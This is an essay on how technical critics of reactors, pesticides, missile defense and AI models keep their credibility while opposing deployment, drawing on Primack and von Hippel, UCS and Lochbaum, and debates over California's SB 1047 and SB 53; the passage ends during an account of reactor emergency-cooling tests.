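# How technical safety critics keep their credibility while opposing deployment

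## What a technical critic does and why credibility matters

A technical critic is a person with relevant expertise who argues on technical grounds that a product should not be deployed (put into real use), or should not be deployed yet. Engineers have made that argument about reactors and aircraft, physicians about drugs, and computer scientists about driverless cars and AI models. Some worked for the developer, some for the regulator, and some had no official role. Their requests range from one more test to permanent withdrawal.

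Who takes that step depends on the technology. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design before airlines may fly it, relying on the manufacturer's own engineers for much of the checking. The Food and Drug Administration approves a drug after reviewing the maker's trial data, sometimes with advice from a panel of outside experts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1975, licenses reactors, and outsiders can gain a formal role in its hearings. Manufacturers of driverless cars certify for themselves that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and some states, including California, also require permits. Most AI models face no licensing decision. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, authorizes no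 mandatory license, but the administration has since held back particular models. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress attacks this practice as licensing under another name.

### Credibility and its audiences

A critic needs people to listen before they have checked the argument, and many never will check it. They rely instead on credibility, their belief that the speaker is competent, honest and well-meaning. Aristotle similarly thought that speakers persuade when they show practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill. Hamilton College's *Credibility*, a guide to public speaking, adds that credibility exists in the minds of the audience, who can revise it from one moment to the next, a point critics tend to forget. Researchers measure much the same qualities. *Source Credibility Measures*, a page by the communication scholar James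 McCroskey, traces the questionnaires from a 1966 version covering competence and trustworthiness to a fuller one that includes goodwill. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) used competence, integrity, benevolence and openness.

An audience can consider a critic competent without trusting them. People generally rate scientists' competence above their benevolence and integrity, and rate their openness lowest, according to research reviewed in *'Follow the science'*, a study of trust in experts during the coronavirus pandemic. The gap between competence and trust is wide for AI scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked 1,716 American adults in February 2025 to rate their agreement with statements about scientists from 1 to 5. AI scientists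 averaged 3.65 for competence, 2.97 for trustworthiness and 2.67 for sharing the respondent's values, while scientists in general averaged 3.91, 3.56 and 3.19. AI scientists trailed by 0.26 points on competence and 0.59 on trustworthiness. The survey did not separate people who build AI from people who warn about it, so it is unclear whether the distrust extends to safety researchers. If it does, adding technical detail would strengthen their perceived competence, which needs the least help.

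At least four audiences judge a technical critic. The deciding body (a regulator, a court, a company's board) needs evidence it can cite and later defend. Fellow specialists can check the work, and their opinion of its quality counts most. The developer's staff hold the data, usually know the product better than the critic does, and may take a public attack personally. The press and public can rarely check anything, so they rely on signs such as titles, sponsors and tone.

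A critic can gain credibility with one of these audiences and lose it with another. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the worry that science loses credibility with the public when scientists take public positions from the worry that colleagues start to doubt those scientists' ability to produce objective knowledge. These risks are separate, so a critic worried about losing credibility needs to consider which audience might lose trust in them.

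### Two versions of the anti-progress charge

Most critics of a deployment eventually hear that they are against progress. The accusation may be personal, as when critics are called Luddites (after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s) or, in arguments about AI, doomers. Such labels are claims about the critic's motives and temperament, and they cast doubt on both goodwill and competence. More evidence about the product does little to counter them, because people who accept the label already have an explanation for why the critic keeps producing evidence.

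The accusation may instead be that delay allows harm the technology would have prevented had it arrived sooner. Patients go without a drug, or people die in crashes that a better driver, human or not, would have avoided. Policy makers use a looser version in which the loss is growth or national advantage. The White House order attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. An opponent can press this charge while conceding that the critic is honest, able and correct about the defect. In principle, someone can try to settle it by counting the harms on both sides, and sometimes the count will go against the critic.

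Opponents often switch between challenging a critic's good faith and asking about delay, and critics also confuse the two when they treat a fair question about delay as an insult. The challenge calls for some demonstration of good faith, and the question calls for an estimate.

### When outsiders win

In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the American physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel examined when outside critics succeed, by studying disputes over a planned supersonic airliner, antiballistic missiles, the insecticide DDT, a herbicide, cyclamate sweeteners, chemical weapons and reactor safety. They report that in every dispute, officials had ignored or misrepresented much of the most important technical advice, and scientists' public actions affected the outcome much more than their confidential advice.

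*When Outsiders Can Be Effective* uses the nerve gas bombs that the Army stored under the approach path to Denver's airport as its model of an easy fight, though the critics had to win it more than once. A group of scientists, the Colorado Committee for Environmental Information, made the danger public. Nobody in the Army had much reason to defend storing the bombs there, so the Army offered to ship them across the country in about twenty trainloads and dump them in the Atlantic. After an outcry over the trains, it agreed to destroy the gas on site. The program stalled once the public relaxed, and the Army agreed to begin only in the summer of 1973, under renewed pressure from Denver.

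In the hard fights, where billions of dollars were at stake, the authors found that success depended on several things besides the merits of the argument.

Timing was one factor in whether critics were heard. A few biologists protested for years against American herbicide spraying over Vietnam, but hardly anyone listened until the public had turned against the war. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society, only then paid for an expedition to document the damage.

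Personal danger mattered as well. The chapter specifies a danger that is obvious to members of "the middle or upper class public," openly acknowledging whose fears carry weight. Strategists had argued about nuclear weapons for years while most educated people ignored them. Then the Johnson administration decided to place defensive missiles with hydrogen warheads in the suburbs of large cities, and scientists pointed out that one might go off by accident. The Nixon administration moved the missiles to North Dakota, but by then Congress was paying attention, and according to the chapter, the wider reexamination that followed led to the program's demise. In an earlier article in *Science*, von Hippel and Primack (1972) concede that most experts considered accidental detonation a minor issue. It nevertheless moved suburban residents to act, and the arguments that specialists thought more important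 got a hearing afterwards. It seems safer for a critic to treat this as evidence of what draws public attention than as permission to lead with whatever frightens people, because von Hippel and Primack also warn about false alarms in the same article.

A critic needs a suitable forum when a danger does not frighten anyone directly. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had described what DDT did to wildlife, but the threat to people was still unclear to the public. The Environmental Defense Fund, a group that brought environmental lawsuits, sued on Long Island and in Michigan as part of a campaign against DDT. Only about half a dozen scientists organized the campaign, though more than a hundred expert witnesses supported it. The courts declined jurisdiction, but the evidence persuaded local officials to stop using DDT anyway. In later suits, federal judges ruled on whether the agency had properly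 considered the hazards, not on whether DDT was dangerous, and often sent the matter back. When a federal hearing examiner ruled against the critics, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed and found their case persuasive. A formal record can therefore still persuade officials after an adverse ruling, as the AEC's hearings on reactor cooling also showed. Critics of AI models mostly lack such a forum, because without a licensing decision there is usually no hearing where they can file evidence.

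Local debates gave critics a way to be heard. The national arguments over reactors and missile defense both grew out of disputes about particular sites, and a few scientists with a good case can get a meeting with a mayor but not with a President. Local newspapers were less dependable, and the Colorado group at first found it easier to get coverage in the national press than at home.

### The "kook" question

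The remaining factor is the critic's own credibility. The paper describes a challenge that every outsider faces from the first public statement: people ask why they should believe the critic when officials have the best experts at their disposal. "How do we know that you're not ..."

Brian Martin, an Australian academic who writes about dissent, wrote *Strip the Experts* as a manual for challenging expert opinion. He draws his examples from opponents of nuclear power, creationists, opponents of water fluoridation and defenders of tobacco. All of them can use the same tactics, such as seizing on an expert's factual slip or stressing uncertainty, and Martin says he sides with the experts in some of these cases. An audience that sees only the tactics cannot tell whether a critic has a sound case.

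Primack and von Hippel collected several ways in which critics had met the question:

- Carson published a compelling and heavily documented book. It did not convince everyone, but it got her arguments a hearing.
- The scientists who studied herbicide damage in Vietnam went under the sponsorship of the AAAS.
- The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, quoted studies that the AEC itself had sponsored and that contradicted its official position.
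- The Colorado committee turned the question around. It challenged the responsible agencies to give the basis for their assurances of safety, and attached a list of specific technical questions whose answers would let others judge for themselves.

The 1972 article adds, a little ruefully, that winning over the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also worked.

Three of the four methods on that list rely on documents, a scientific society, or the opponent's own research, which the audience can trust independently of the critic. The Colorado method needs less outside support because it shifts the burden of proof to the agency, which loses credibility if it has no good answer, no matter who asked the question. The risk for the critic is that the agency may answer well.

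Credibility with one audience could also help critics reach another. In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin used only unclassified information to explain in *Scientific American* how enemy missiles could get through the proposed missile defense system fairly easily. Readers knew that competent editors had reviewed the article. It persuaded scientists who had taken no part in the dispute, and many of them then made the case to the public and Congress.

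In return, the authors ask specialists not to lend scientific authority to a political position without stating the technical grounds for their opinion. They ask scientists to be at least as accurate in public statements as they strive to be in scientific work. They also ask critics for a sense of proportion. In 1972 they give the usual reason, that after a false alarm people may ignore the next justified one, and add that people may heed the false alarm and the country may rush into something foolish.

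It is harder to say how many critics kept to these rules. Primack and von Hippel thought that surprisingly few critics exaggerated and that censure from colleagues kept scientists honest. But this was only their impression, and they wanted more scientists to speak out. Others disagreed at the time. In 1971 the Operations Research Society of America published a report attacking several scientists' testimony against missile defense, an attack Primack and von Hippel considered narrow and unjustified. The rules make sense either way, but the two physicists had little evidence for their claim that the profession enforces them.

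### Judging the cases

Sorting critics into the vindicated and the discredited mixes up at least four questions: whether the critic was heard, whether the decision changed, whether the warning was right, and whether the critic kept his or her standing, and with which audience.

Whether critics are right, whether they change the decision, and whether they keep their standing are separate questions. Martin points out that the hazards of smoking were known long before governments did much about them, so the warnings were correct but had little effect on policy at first. Early opponents of fluoridation stopped it in some towns with minimal evidence of harm, helped by public dislike of government tampering with the water. A critic can also change a decision and lose their career over it, or be wrong and keep people's respect because their reasoning was open and their error honest.

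The surviving cases are also a biased sample. Primack and von Hippel chose issues that had "erupted into national debates," so somebody had already got a hearing. They acknowledged in 1972 that they could as easily have listed cases in which scientists' protests had little effect. This bias weakens the evidence for their success factors more than they acknowledge, because we can't tell from a list of successes whether the forgotten critics also had careful documentation, a respected sponsor and a local angle, and lost anyway.

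People are also more likely to remember critics who were right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred experts each warn against a different product and ten are right. People remember nine of the ten correct warnings, because a disaster followed or nearly did, but only five of the ninety mistaken ones. Nine of the fourteen remembered warnings, or 64 percent, were then correct, compared with 10 percent of all the warnings. A reader of famous cases would conclude that experts who issue warnings are usually right.

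Warnings that people heeded are hard to judge for a different reason. If a regulator refuses a product, any accident or benefit it would have caused never happens, so it may never become clear whether the critic prevented a disaster or blocked something useful. A documented case can show, step by step, how a critic got people to listen, and that a given approach can work. Finding out how often it works requires experiments, or records that include forgotten warnings.

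## Choosing how much to oppose and what to ask for

A critic who thinks a product is unsafe has to decide whether to object to that product, to the lack of a particular safeguard, or to the technology as a whole. In 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) could have chosen any of these. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes how the group began with a single plant, Boston Edison's new Pilgrim reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. Its members worried about the radioactivity the plant would release in normal operation and its closeness to Boston. While preparing for the licensing hearing, they learned that an emergency cooling system had failed in small government tests, which raised doubts about every reactor that relied on one. Other critics wanted to halt licensing and close the 11 plants then running, according to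 *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history.

A critic who makes a broader objection faces more opponents and has more to prove. UCS faced one utility over Pilgrim, but when it questioned reactor cooling it faced the reactor manufacturers, the utilities and the AEC. Someone who opposes nuclear power altogether must also explain where the electricity will come from, and a physicist who understands fuel rods may have no special expertise in that.

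Critics can decide what to ask for separately from how much they oppose a technology. A critic who distrusts the whole technology may ask only for a test, while one who favors it may want a particular plant shut immediately.

### Remedies from mildest to strongest

| Remedy | What it costs the developer | What the critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Further test or disclosure | Staff time, and the risk of an unwelcome result | An important question is open, and the answer could change the decision |
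| Warning | Some lost sales | A specific hazard that users could avoid if they knew of it |
| Limits on use | Lost customers or output | The danger lies in particular uses, users or operating conditions |
| Staged release | Slower income, plus monitoring | Early use would reveal problems that tests miss, in time to stop |
| Delay | Idle capital and lost ground, growing every month | Someone will learn or fix a particular thing in the interval, and it is worth the wait |
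| Refusal | Most of the investment in the product | The expected harm exceeds the benefit, and no milder remedy would cure it |
| Withdrawal | The investment, plus liability and stranded users | The same as for refusal, and that users will be better off with whatever replaces the product |

Two petitions by David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at UCS, are examples of mild opposition. NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2002) records that he asked the agency that year to order independent verification of issues connected with a damaged reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. NRC's *Receipt of Request for Action Under 10 CFR 2.206* records that in 2006 he asked it to demand information about certain monitoring systems from the owners of American reactors. Neither request required him to prove that any plant was too dangerous to run.

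The table ranks remedies by how much they restrict the developer, but a more restrictive remedy does not always cost more. Primack and von Hippel report that each month's delay in starting up new reactors would cost the utilities millions of dollars. Utilities at first refused to pay for cooling towers, which keep a plant from overheating the river it draws on. But critics could cause delays, and Walker and Wellock say the companies came to find lawsuits, postponements and lost public esteem harder to bear than the expense of the towers. By 1971, most nuclear plants under construction or planned on inland waterways included cooling systems.

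A critic can also ask for a long delay while calling it a test. A comprehensive program of tests on emergency cooling would have taken years, so the AEC adopted interim criteria that capped the heat a reactor could generate, which in effect limited its use. It is unclear how restrictive the criteria were. Walker and Wellock say that some plants would have had to reduce their power, whereas Primack and von Hippel say that every reactor running or up for licensing could satisfy the criteria. When critics request more testing, developers may fairly ask how long it will take and which result would let them proceed.

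### Gofman and Tamplin: from a tenfold cut to zero

John Gofman, a physician and chemist, directed biomedical research at the AEC-funded Livermore laboratory in California, where Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group under him. The fullest account of how their demands grew is J. Samuel Walker's *Fallout over Radiation* (1992), a chapter of an NRC-sponsored history.

They began by correcting another critic. The physicist Ernest Sternglass had claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed some 375,000 infants. In April 1969 Tamplin argued that Sternglass had overstated the effect at least a hundredfold, but he still estimated as many as 4,000 infant and 8,000 fetal deaths. John Totter, an AEC division director, welcomed the criticism of Sternglass but wanted Tamplin to send his own estimates to a technical journal with expert referees, which Tamplin refused to do.

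That autumn the pair turned to reactors. They calculated that if everyone in the United States received the permissible dose of 0.17 rads a year for life, about 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. They conceded that actual exposure from atomic energy was far below that level, said they supported nuclear power, and asked the authorities to cut the permitted dose by at least a factor of ten.

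The AEC's scientists had two substantial replies. Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from high doses, despite strong indications that the same dose does less harm when received slowly. They had also assumed that the whole country would be exposed at the limits set for a plant's boundary, which was impossible because not everyone could live there. One commissioner estimated that the plants then running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer or leukemia a year.

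But the two sides were closer on policy than they knew. The AEC's own regulatory staff was proposing cuts of more than tenfold, despite strong opposition inside the agency, and the colleagues who attacked Gofman and Tamplin seem to have been unaware of this.

The dispute then turned personal. A Livermore manager pressed Tamplin to rewrite a conference paper that called for a moratorium on building new plants. The AEC circulated a rebuttal to the press. By March 1970 Gofman was saying of AEC officials that there was "not a shred of honesty in any one of them." The two scientists raised their cancer estimate to 32,000 cases a year and, instead of a tenfold cut in allowable releases, demanded a cut to zero. In July the *Washington Post* reported that eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff had been moved to other work. The laboratory cited budgets and priorities, but Walker, writing for the agency's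 successor, concludes that the transfers were retaliatory.

The effect on their credibility depended on the audience. Newspapers and several state officials took up their case, and the reprisal made them more believable to people who already distrusted the AEC. But they lost credibility with many of their peers. Twenty-nine radiation experts complained to Congress that the pair had alarmed the public needlessly, and even a respectful article in *Science* faulted them for "verbal overkill."

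In June 1971 the AEC proposed new design objectives for reactors. One would limit the dose to a person living at the plant boundary to 5 millirem a year, a hundredth of the existing limit of 500. Gofman and Tamplin had first requested only a tenfold reduction. Utility executives complained that the agency had "capitulated to the demands of Gofman and Tamplin."

They had some reason to think so. Walker believes the AEC would probably not have defied Congress's atomic energy committee and much of the industry without pressure from critics. But he says the agency also acted because existing plants could generally meet the objectives already and because it feared that the new Environmental Protection Agency would act first. Neither scientist had much influence on the number itself. The staff had consulted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who suggested a ceiling of 10 millirem, and AEC officials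 looked for ways to use his proposal.

The new objectives were also guidelines that left the 500 millirem limit in place. Tamplin called them a step in the right direction, while Gofman said they changed nothing. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost* credits the AEC's actions of 1970 and 1971 with quieting the radiation debate, but Walker says they neither impressed the harshest critics nor ended the controversy. Reactor construction continued. Gofman and Tamplin helped win more than they had first asked for, but the demands they added later failed and lost them the support of colleagues who might have backed a cut in the limit.

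### The Union of Concerned Scientists: from one reactor to energy policy

UCS won technical respect while its requests were still narrow. Three of its members visited Oak Ridge, an AEC laboratory, in November 1971. The laboratory's associate director then wrote to headquarters that the group's technical publication and "professional integrity" had justified the meeting. He added that the physicist Henry Kendall had used the laboratory's data properly, within the limits of its accuracy. The hearings on reactor cooling that followed exposed doubts among the AEC's own experts.

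By the end of 1974 the group had moved away from formal intervention and toward educating the public, according to its chairman, James MacKenzie, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Opposes Maine Nuclear Plant* (1974). In August 1975 the group released a declaration, signed by more than 2,000 scientists and engineers, asking Congress and President Ford for a "drastic reduction" in reactor construction and a suspension of reactor exports.

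The request was large, given that the lowest of the AEC's four forecasts in early 1974 was 231 nuclear plants by 1985 and 850 by 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The grounds for opposition had also widened. The Harvard Crimson (1975) reported that the declaration cited unproven safety systems and the lack of a proven way to dispose of waste, but also warned that terrorists might steal plutonium and that the precautions against sabotage might produce a police state. One sponsor, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, said that "nuclear power just isn't worth it." Chemists and biologists can have sound opinions about police powers, but their training gives those opinions no extra weight.

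The best case against the declaration was already in print. *The Federation of American Scientists raises its voice* (Physics Today, 1975) compares two letters on nuclear power that rival groups of scientists released in January 1975. Hans Bethe, who had helped lead the scientific attack on missile defense, organized one. He and 31 others, including Lederberg, saw "no reasonable alternative to an increased use of nuclear power" and thought the critics lacked perspective on the fuel crisis. Ralph Nader and eight scientists signed the opposing letter, which UCS organized. They argued that safe designs would not be enough if utilities built or ran the plants badly, and they asked the President to review the policy personally.

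Bethe's objection would have been irrelevant at the Pilgrim hearing, where nobody had to settle the nation's energy supply, but it was the right one to raise against a call to curtail construction across the country. American utilities stopped ordering reactors by the end of the decade, though the declaration probably deserves little credit for that, because demand for electricity had slowed and construction costs had soared.

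### David Lochbaum: one plant at a time

Lochbaum came to UCS after 17 years in the nuclear industry. In 1992, while working as a contractor at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, he and his colleague Donald Prevatte found a flaw in the system that cooled used fuel. The utility did not respond, so they went to the NRC and later to Congress. *Dave Lochbaum and UCS* (1996), an Energy Daily article that the consultant Paul Blanch emailed to NRC staff, says the utility made some changes and the NRC was slow to act but began a broad review of similar designs. According to the University of Pittsburgh's Thornburgh Forum, owners eventually corrected the problem at Susquehanna and other plants across the country.

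David Lochbaum told his story in an interview with the industry's own magazine, Nuclear News (2008). He kept getting work after Susquehanna. Another plant hired him to examine its fuel pool because, he said, nobody would scrutinize it harder. When the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) interviewed him in 1996, several reactors were closing. UCS staff were asking how to restart the troubled ones safely, fearing that coal would replace the lost power.

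UCS under Lochbaum mostly asked the NRC to enforce its existing rules. In 1998 he scored ten plants on safety and found that the best performer, Surry in Virginia, also produced the cheapest electricity of any American reactor at the time. That gave owners a financial reason to listen, although one plant is weak evidence of a link between safety and low cost. He praised the NRC's handling of the Palo Verde plant and rejected the charge that the agency was too much of an industry advocate. He claimed only partial credit for UCS in creating the NRC's system for overseeing reactors.

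Regulators in return treated Lochbaum as a competent adversary. NRC's *David Lochbaum* records that the agency employed him in 2009 to teach reactor technology to its inspectors. He went back to UCS a year later.

The weakness of working case by case is that the critic depends on officials being willing to act on a strong case, as Davis-Besse showed. Lochbaum said NRC staff had found that the plant failed four of five safety criteria and probably the fifth, but senior managers wanted absolute proof before shutting it down.

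The size of a request is only one possible reason these critics gained or lost respect. Lochbaum made modest requests, but he had also worked inside plants, was courteous, and dealt with an industry whose reactors were mostly already running. Gofman and Tamplin changed their tone and their demand within the same few months, so nobody can tell which change alienated their colleagues.

### Should AI critics say everything they believe?

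AI safety advocates disagree over much the same choice. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), urges colleagues to state their full view. He thinks companies racing to build AI far more capable than humans are likely to kill everyone.

Soares argues that listeners pick up on embarrassment, so someone who presents a belief as shameful teaches them to treat it that way. His larger claim is that people who hide their main concern waste their meetings with officials. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest thing the other guests said was that AI might help Iranians figure out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also thinks listeners notice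 when what people ask for doesn't match what they believe. A listener may reasonably wonder why someone who believes everybody is about to die would ask for annual reports, and may suspect another motive, such as a wish to protect established companies from competition.

Nate Soares offers some evidence from advance readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. This was better than he expected, but praising a book does not commit anyone to a policy. He admits that most elected officials declined to comment and that no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would yet endorse it publicly.

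The most practical objection from his critics, many of whom also fear AI, is that legislators need votes. A bill that describes AI as an extinction threat is easier to attack, and it is hard to name an opponent whom the stronger wording would have won over. Some add that a movement with little support should use its credibility to gain more supporters, and that condemning AI developers too early invites the public to choose between respected scientists and people whose warnings sound like a film plot. They also attribute much of Washington's growing interest to better AI models, which they say would have moved officials even if advocates had spoken more politely.

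Soares replies that caution reduces credibility too. An advocate who talks only about AI-assisted bioweapons this year and says next year that AI will kill everyone will have to explain why they didn't say so before. Soares agrees that arrogance can cause a backlash, but distinguishes it from courage.

The most interesting objection comes from people who put the risk nearer 25 percent than 90. Some of them think a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off, so they cannot honestly say "this must stop" without describing how. A qualified statement fully expresses what they believe. Soares still wants them to say plainly that the race is reckless, and several of his critics accept that much. The remaining dispute is whether an audience trusts a person less for an extreme opinion or for having concealed one, and anecdotes about dinners are not enough evidence to settle it.

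Soares's advice also conflates the belief a critic states with the remedy they request. A critic can say they would prefer a worldwide halt, don't expect to get one this year, and think published safety tests would help in the meantime. A modest request looks suspicious mainly when the critic doesn't explain it.

### Two California bills

Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that some of Soares's friends helped draft. He describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, which understates it. The final text would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, which is a conditional refusal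 on the scale of remedies.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and prominent venture investors opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued that it would burden start-ups, that developers who publish their models cannot control what others do with them, and that the federal government should set such rules. Some opponents wanted the state to regulate harmful uses instead of models. Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, considered the bill a minimal precaution. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

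A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not let the state block a release. The AI company Anthropic endorsed it. Trade groups including the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, and opponents complained of a patchwork of state rules, but the campaign against it was much weaker than the one against the earlier bill.

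Wiener may well have succeeded the second time because he asked for less, but several other things had also changed. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and gave him a basis for signing. The largest developers had begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so the new duty required little more of them. In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The earlier fight may also have helped the later bill by making disclosure look like the reasonable compromise.

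Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047 interpret its veto differently. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed, and SB 53 fits that view. Soares thought politicians had mistaken a warning about extinction for ordinary industrial regulation, and SB 53, a disclosure law, does nothing to correct that mistake. He recalls expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the debate, though he says this may be hindsight. The two had different aims, so SB 53 cannot show that either was wrong.

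### When a narrow objection comes from someone who wants a ban

When a critic makes a modest request, opponents often suspect that the critic wants more. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors nuclear power, makes this accusation in *The True Face of the Anti-Nuclear Movement*. It describes the typical opponent today as a well-credentialed expert who claims not to oppose nuclear energy but to find it too expensive, and who helped create the rules that made it so. It argues that as old objections weaken, new ones replace them.

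Some critics who make limited demands do want broader restrictions from the start, and the public record may not show which ones. In about four years, the Union of Concerned Scientists went from contesting one reactor to organizing a petition against most new ones. A utility executive could conclude that the group had wanted this all along. It is at least as likely that its members changed their minds as they learned, because its cofounder Henry Kendall later admitted that when the group began, he did not know the most basic differences between the two main types of commercial reactor.

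The usual advice is to state one's general position first. An audience needs to know it to judge how much weight to give an objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one product in five is unsafe, and that a critic objects to every unsafe product and to nine in ten of the safe ones. The critic's objection raises the chance that a product is unsafe only from 20 percent to about 22. If the critic objected to just one safe product in ten, the chance would rise to about 71 percent. Critics who favor a ban are therefore tempted not to state their position, because their objections carry more weight when the audience doesn't know it.

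After such a disclosure, critics have to support their objection with evidence that others can examine, since their disapproval alone gives others almost no information. That seems fair, and it mainly burdens critics who had relied on their reputation.

Declaring a position does not end suspicion. Gofman and Tamplin began by affirming their support for nuclear power, but within months they were demanding zero releases, so the assurance did not protect them. Lochbaum said that UCS was neutral, but some in the industry still thought it was antinuclear. They could point to a magazine interview in which he said the planet could do without nuclear power, because renewable energy could grow over the next 50 years as nuclear power had over the last 50.

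Besides the declaration, he could point to judgments that someone who secretly wanted to abolish nuclear power would have been unlikely to make. UCS ranked one new design, the Evolutionary Pressurized Water Reactor, above its competitors on safety. It also considered demanding that the government license a waste repository before any new plant, but dropped the idea because it couldn't defend the demand when more than 100 reactors were already running without a repository. A critic who wants a ban can't easily build that kind of record, but can say in advance which result would end a particular objection, and then keep to it. If no result would, the critic should ask for refusal and defend that position. Otherwise, a developer who runs the test and passes will have good reason to feel cheated.

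## Building an objection that opponents can check

If a critic wants a test to be able to settle an objection, the objection has to be specific enough for the developer's own engineers to check. Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford of UCS did this when they challenged the emergency cooling systems in American reactors between 1971 and 1973. Kendall was an experimental physicist at MIT, and Ford was an economist in his twenties who had never studied physics in college. Neither had worked on reactors, and most of their evidence came from the AEC's own reports and staff.

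### What the system had to do

A large water-cooled reactor of the period held about a hundred tons of uranium oxide in tens of thousands of long, thin rods. Water flowing between the rods carried off the heat and kept their zirconium-alloy casing, the cladding, near 600°F. If a main pipe broke, the water would rush out. Losing the water would stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel would keep giving off enough heat to melt the core. The emergency core cooling system, a separate set of pumps, tanks and valves, had to refill the core within a minute or so.

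Damage would start well before anything melted, because hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam. The reaction gives off more heat and hydrogen that can burn or explode, and it leaves the cladding brittle. If the brittle rods shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water could not get through.

For years the AEC counted on the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in whatever escaped. But reactors grew faster than the buildings around them, and in 1967 an AEC task force acknowledged that a molten core might break out. Walker and Wellock explain that from then on, protecting the public meant preventing a meltdown, which depended heavily on the emergency cooling. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that the AEC published the task force's report with a press release that gave no hint of its contents.

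Engineers couldn't break the main pipe of a working power plant as a test, so they used computer programs to predict the water flow and cladding temperatures. The programs simplified a great deal, and the AEC relied on them to decide whether a plant's cooling was good enough to license. A critic who could discredit the programs therefore didn't have to prove that any particular plant was unsafe.

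### A failed test

In November and December 1970, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho ran four experiments, which they called "semiscale," on a model reactor. The model's core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held the emergency water back, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The computer programs had not predicted this. The contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant."

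A failed test is about the easiest objection to check, because the result is on record. The dispute is then over whether the test resembled the product. The AEC had a good reply here, because the model had a single loop of piping and power reactors had two to four, which gave the water other ways to reach the core. Primack and von Hippel, who sided with the critics, concede in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* that the model was unrealistic. They think the failure mainly discredited the programs that had predicted the wrong result. Similarly, a scientist who worked on the experiments was fairly sure that the water would flood a real core but could not quantify the margin of safety.

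UCS went further in its first report on the subject, in July 1971. It concluded that the emergency systems were "likely to fail" if a reactor lost its water. By scaling up a 1957 AEC accident study, it also estimated that, in certain common night-time weather, a large release could kill people as far as 75 miles downwind. NBC and CBS carried the story that evening. Walker says the report contained no new information but put the problem in terms that journalists could easily grasp.

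The 75-mile claim was the better of the two because an opponent could check it by redoing the scaling from the 1957 study, though the figure gave no idea of how probable such a release was. A test on a 9-inch core was not enough evidence for "likely to fail." It supported the weaker statement that the AEC could not yet predict what the water would do, which was still awkward for an agency whose licenses depended on that prediction.

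The AEC had already begun to respond to the test by building the bad result into its rules. Its interim criteria, issued in June 1971, required manufacturers to assume they would lose all the emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying, about a quarter to a third of the supply. When nobody can quickly repeat a failed test at full scale, it is reasonable for the developer to accept the bad result and try to show that the product is safe anyway. But the rest of the manufacturers' demonstration still depended on computer programs.

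### Tests that nobody had run

The AEC had planned a much better test than the semiscale model. In the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, engineers would rupture a pipe on a small working reactor in Idaho and watch the emergency system respond. The contractor had expected to finish the series by September 1972, but by early 1970 the AEC did not expect the final experiments to begin until late 1974. The contractor had managed the work badly, and the AEC had changed the purpose of the tests and imposed strict quality standards. The AEC was also diverting safety research money to the breeder reactor, a design meant to produce more fuel than it used.

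In 1971 Stephen Hanauer, who led the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, learned that the Idaho staff had taken the semiscale model apart to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve researchers on that work were about to lose their jobs. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

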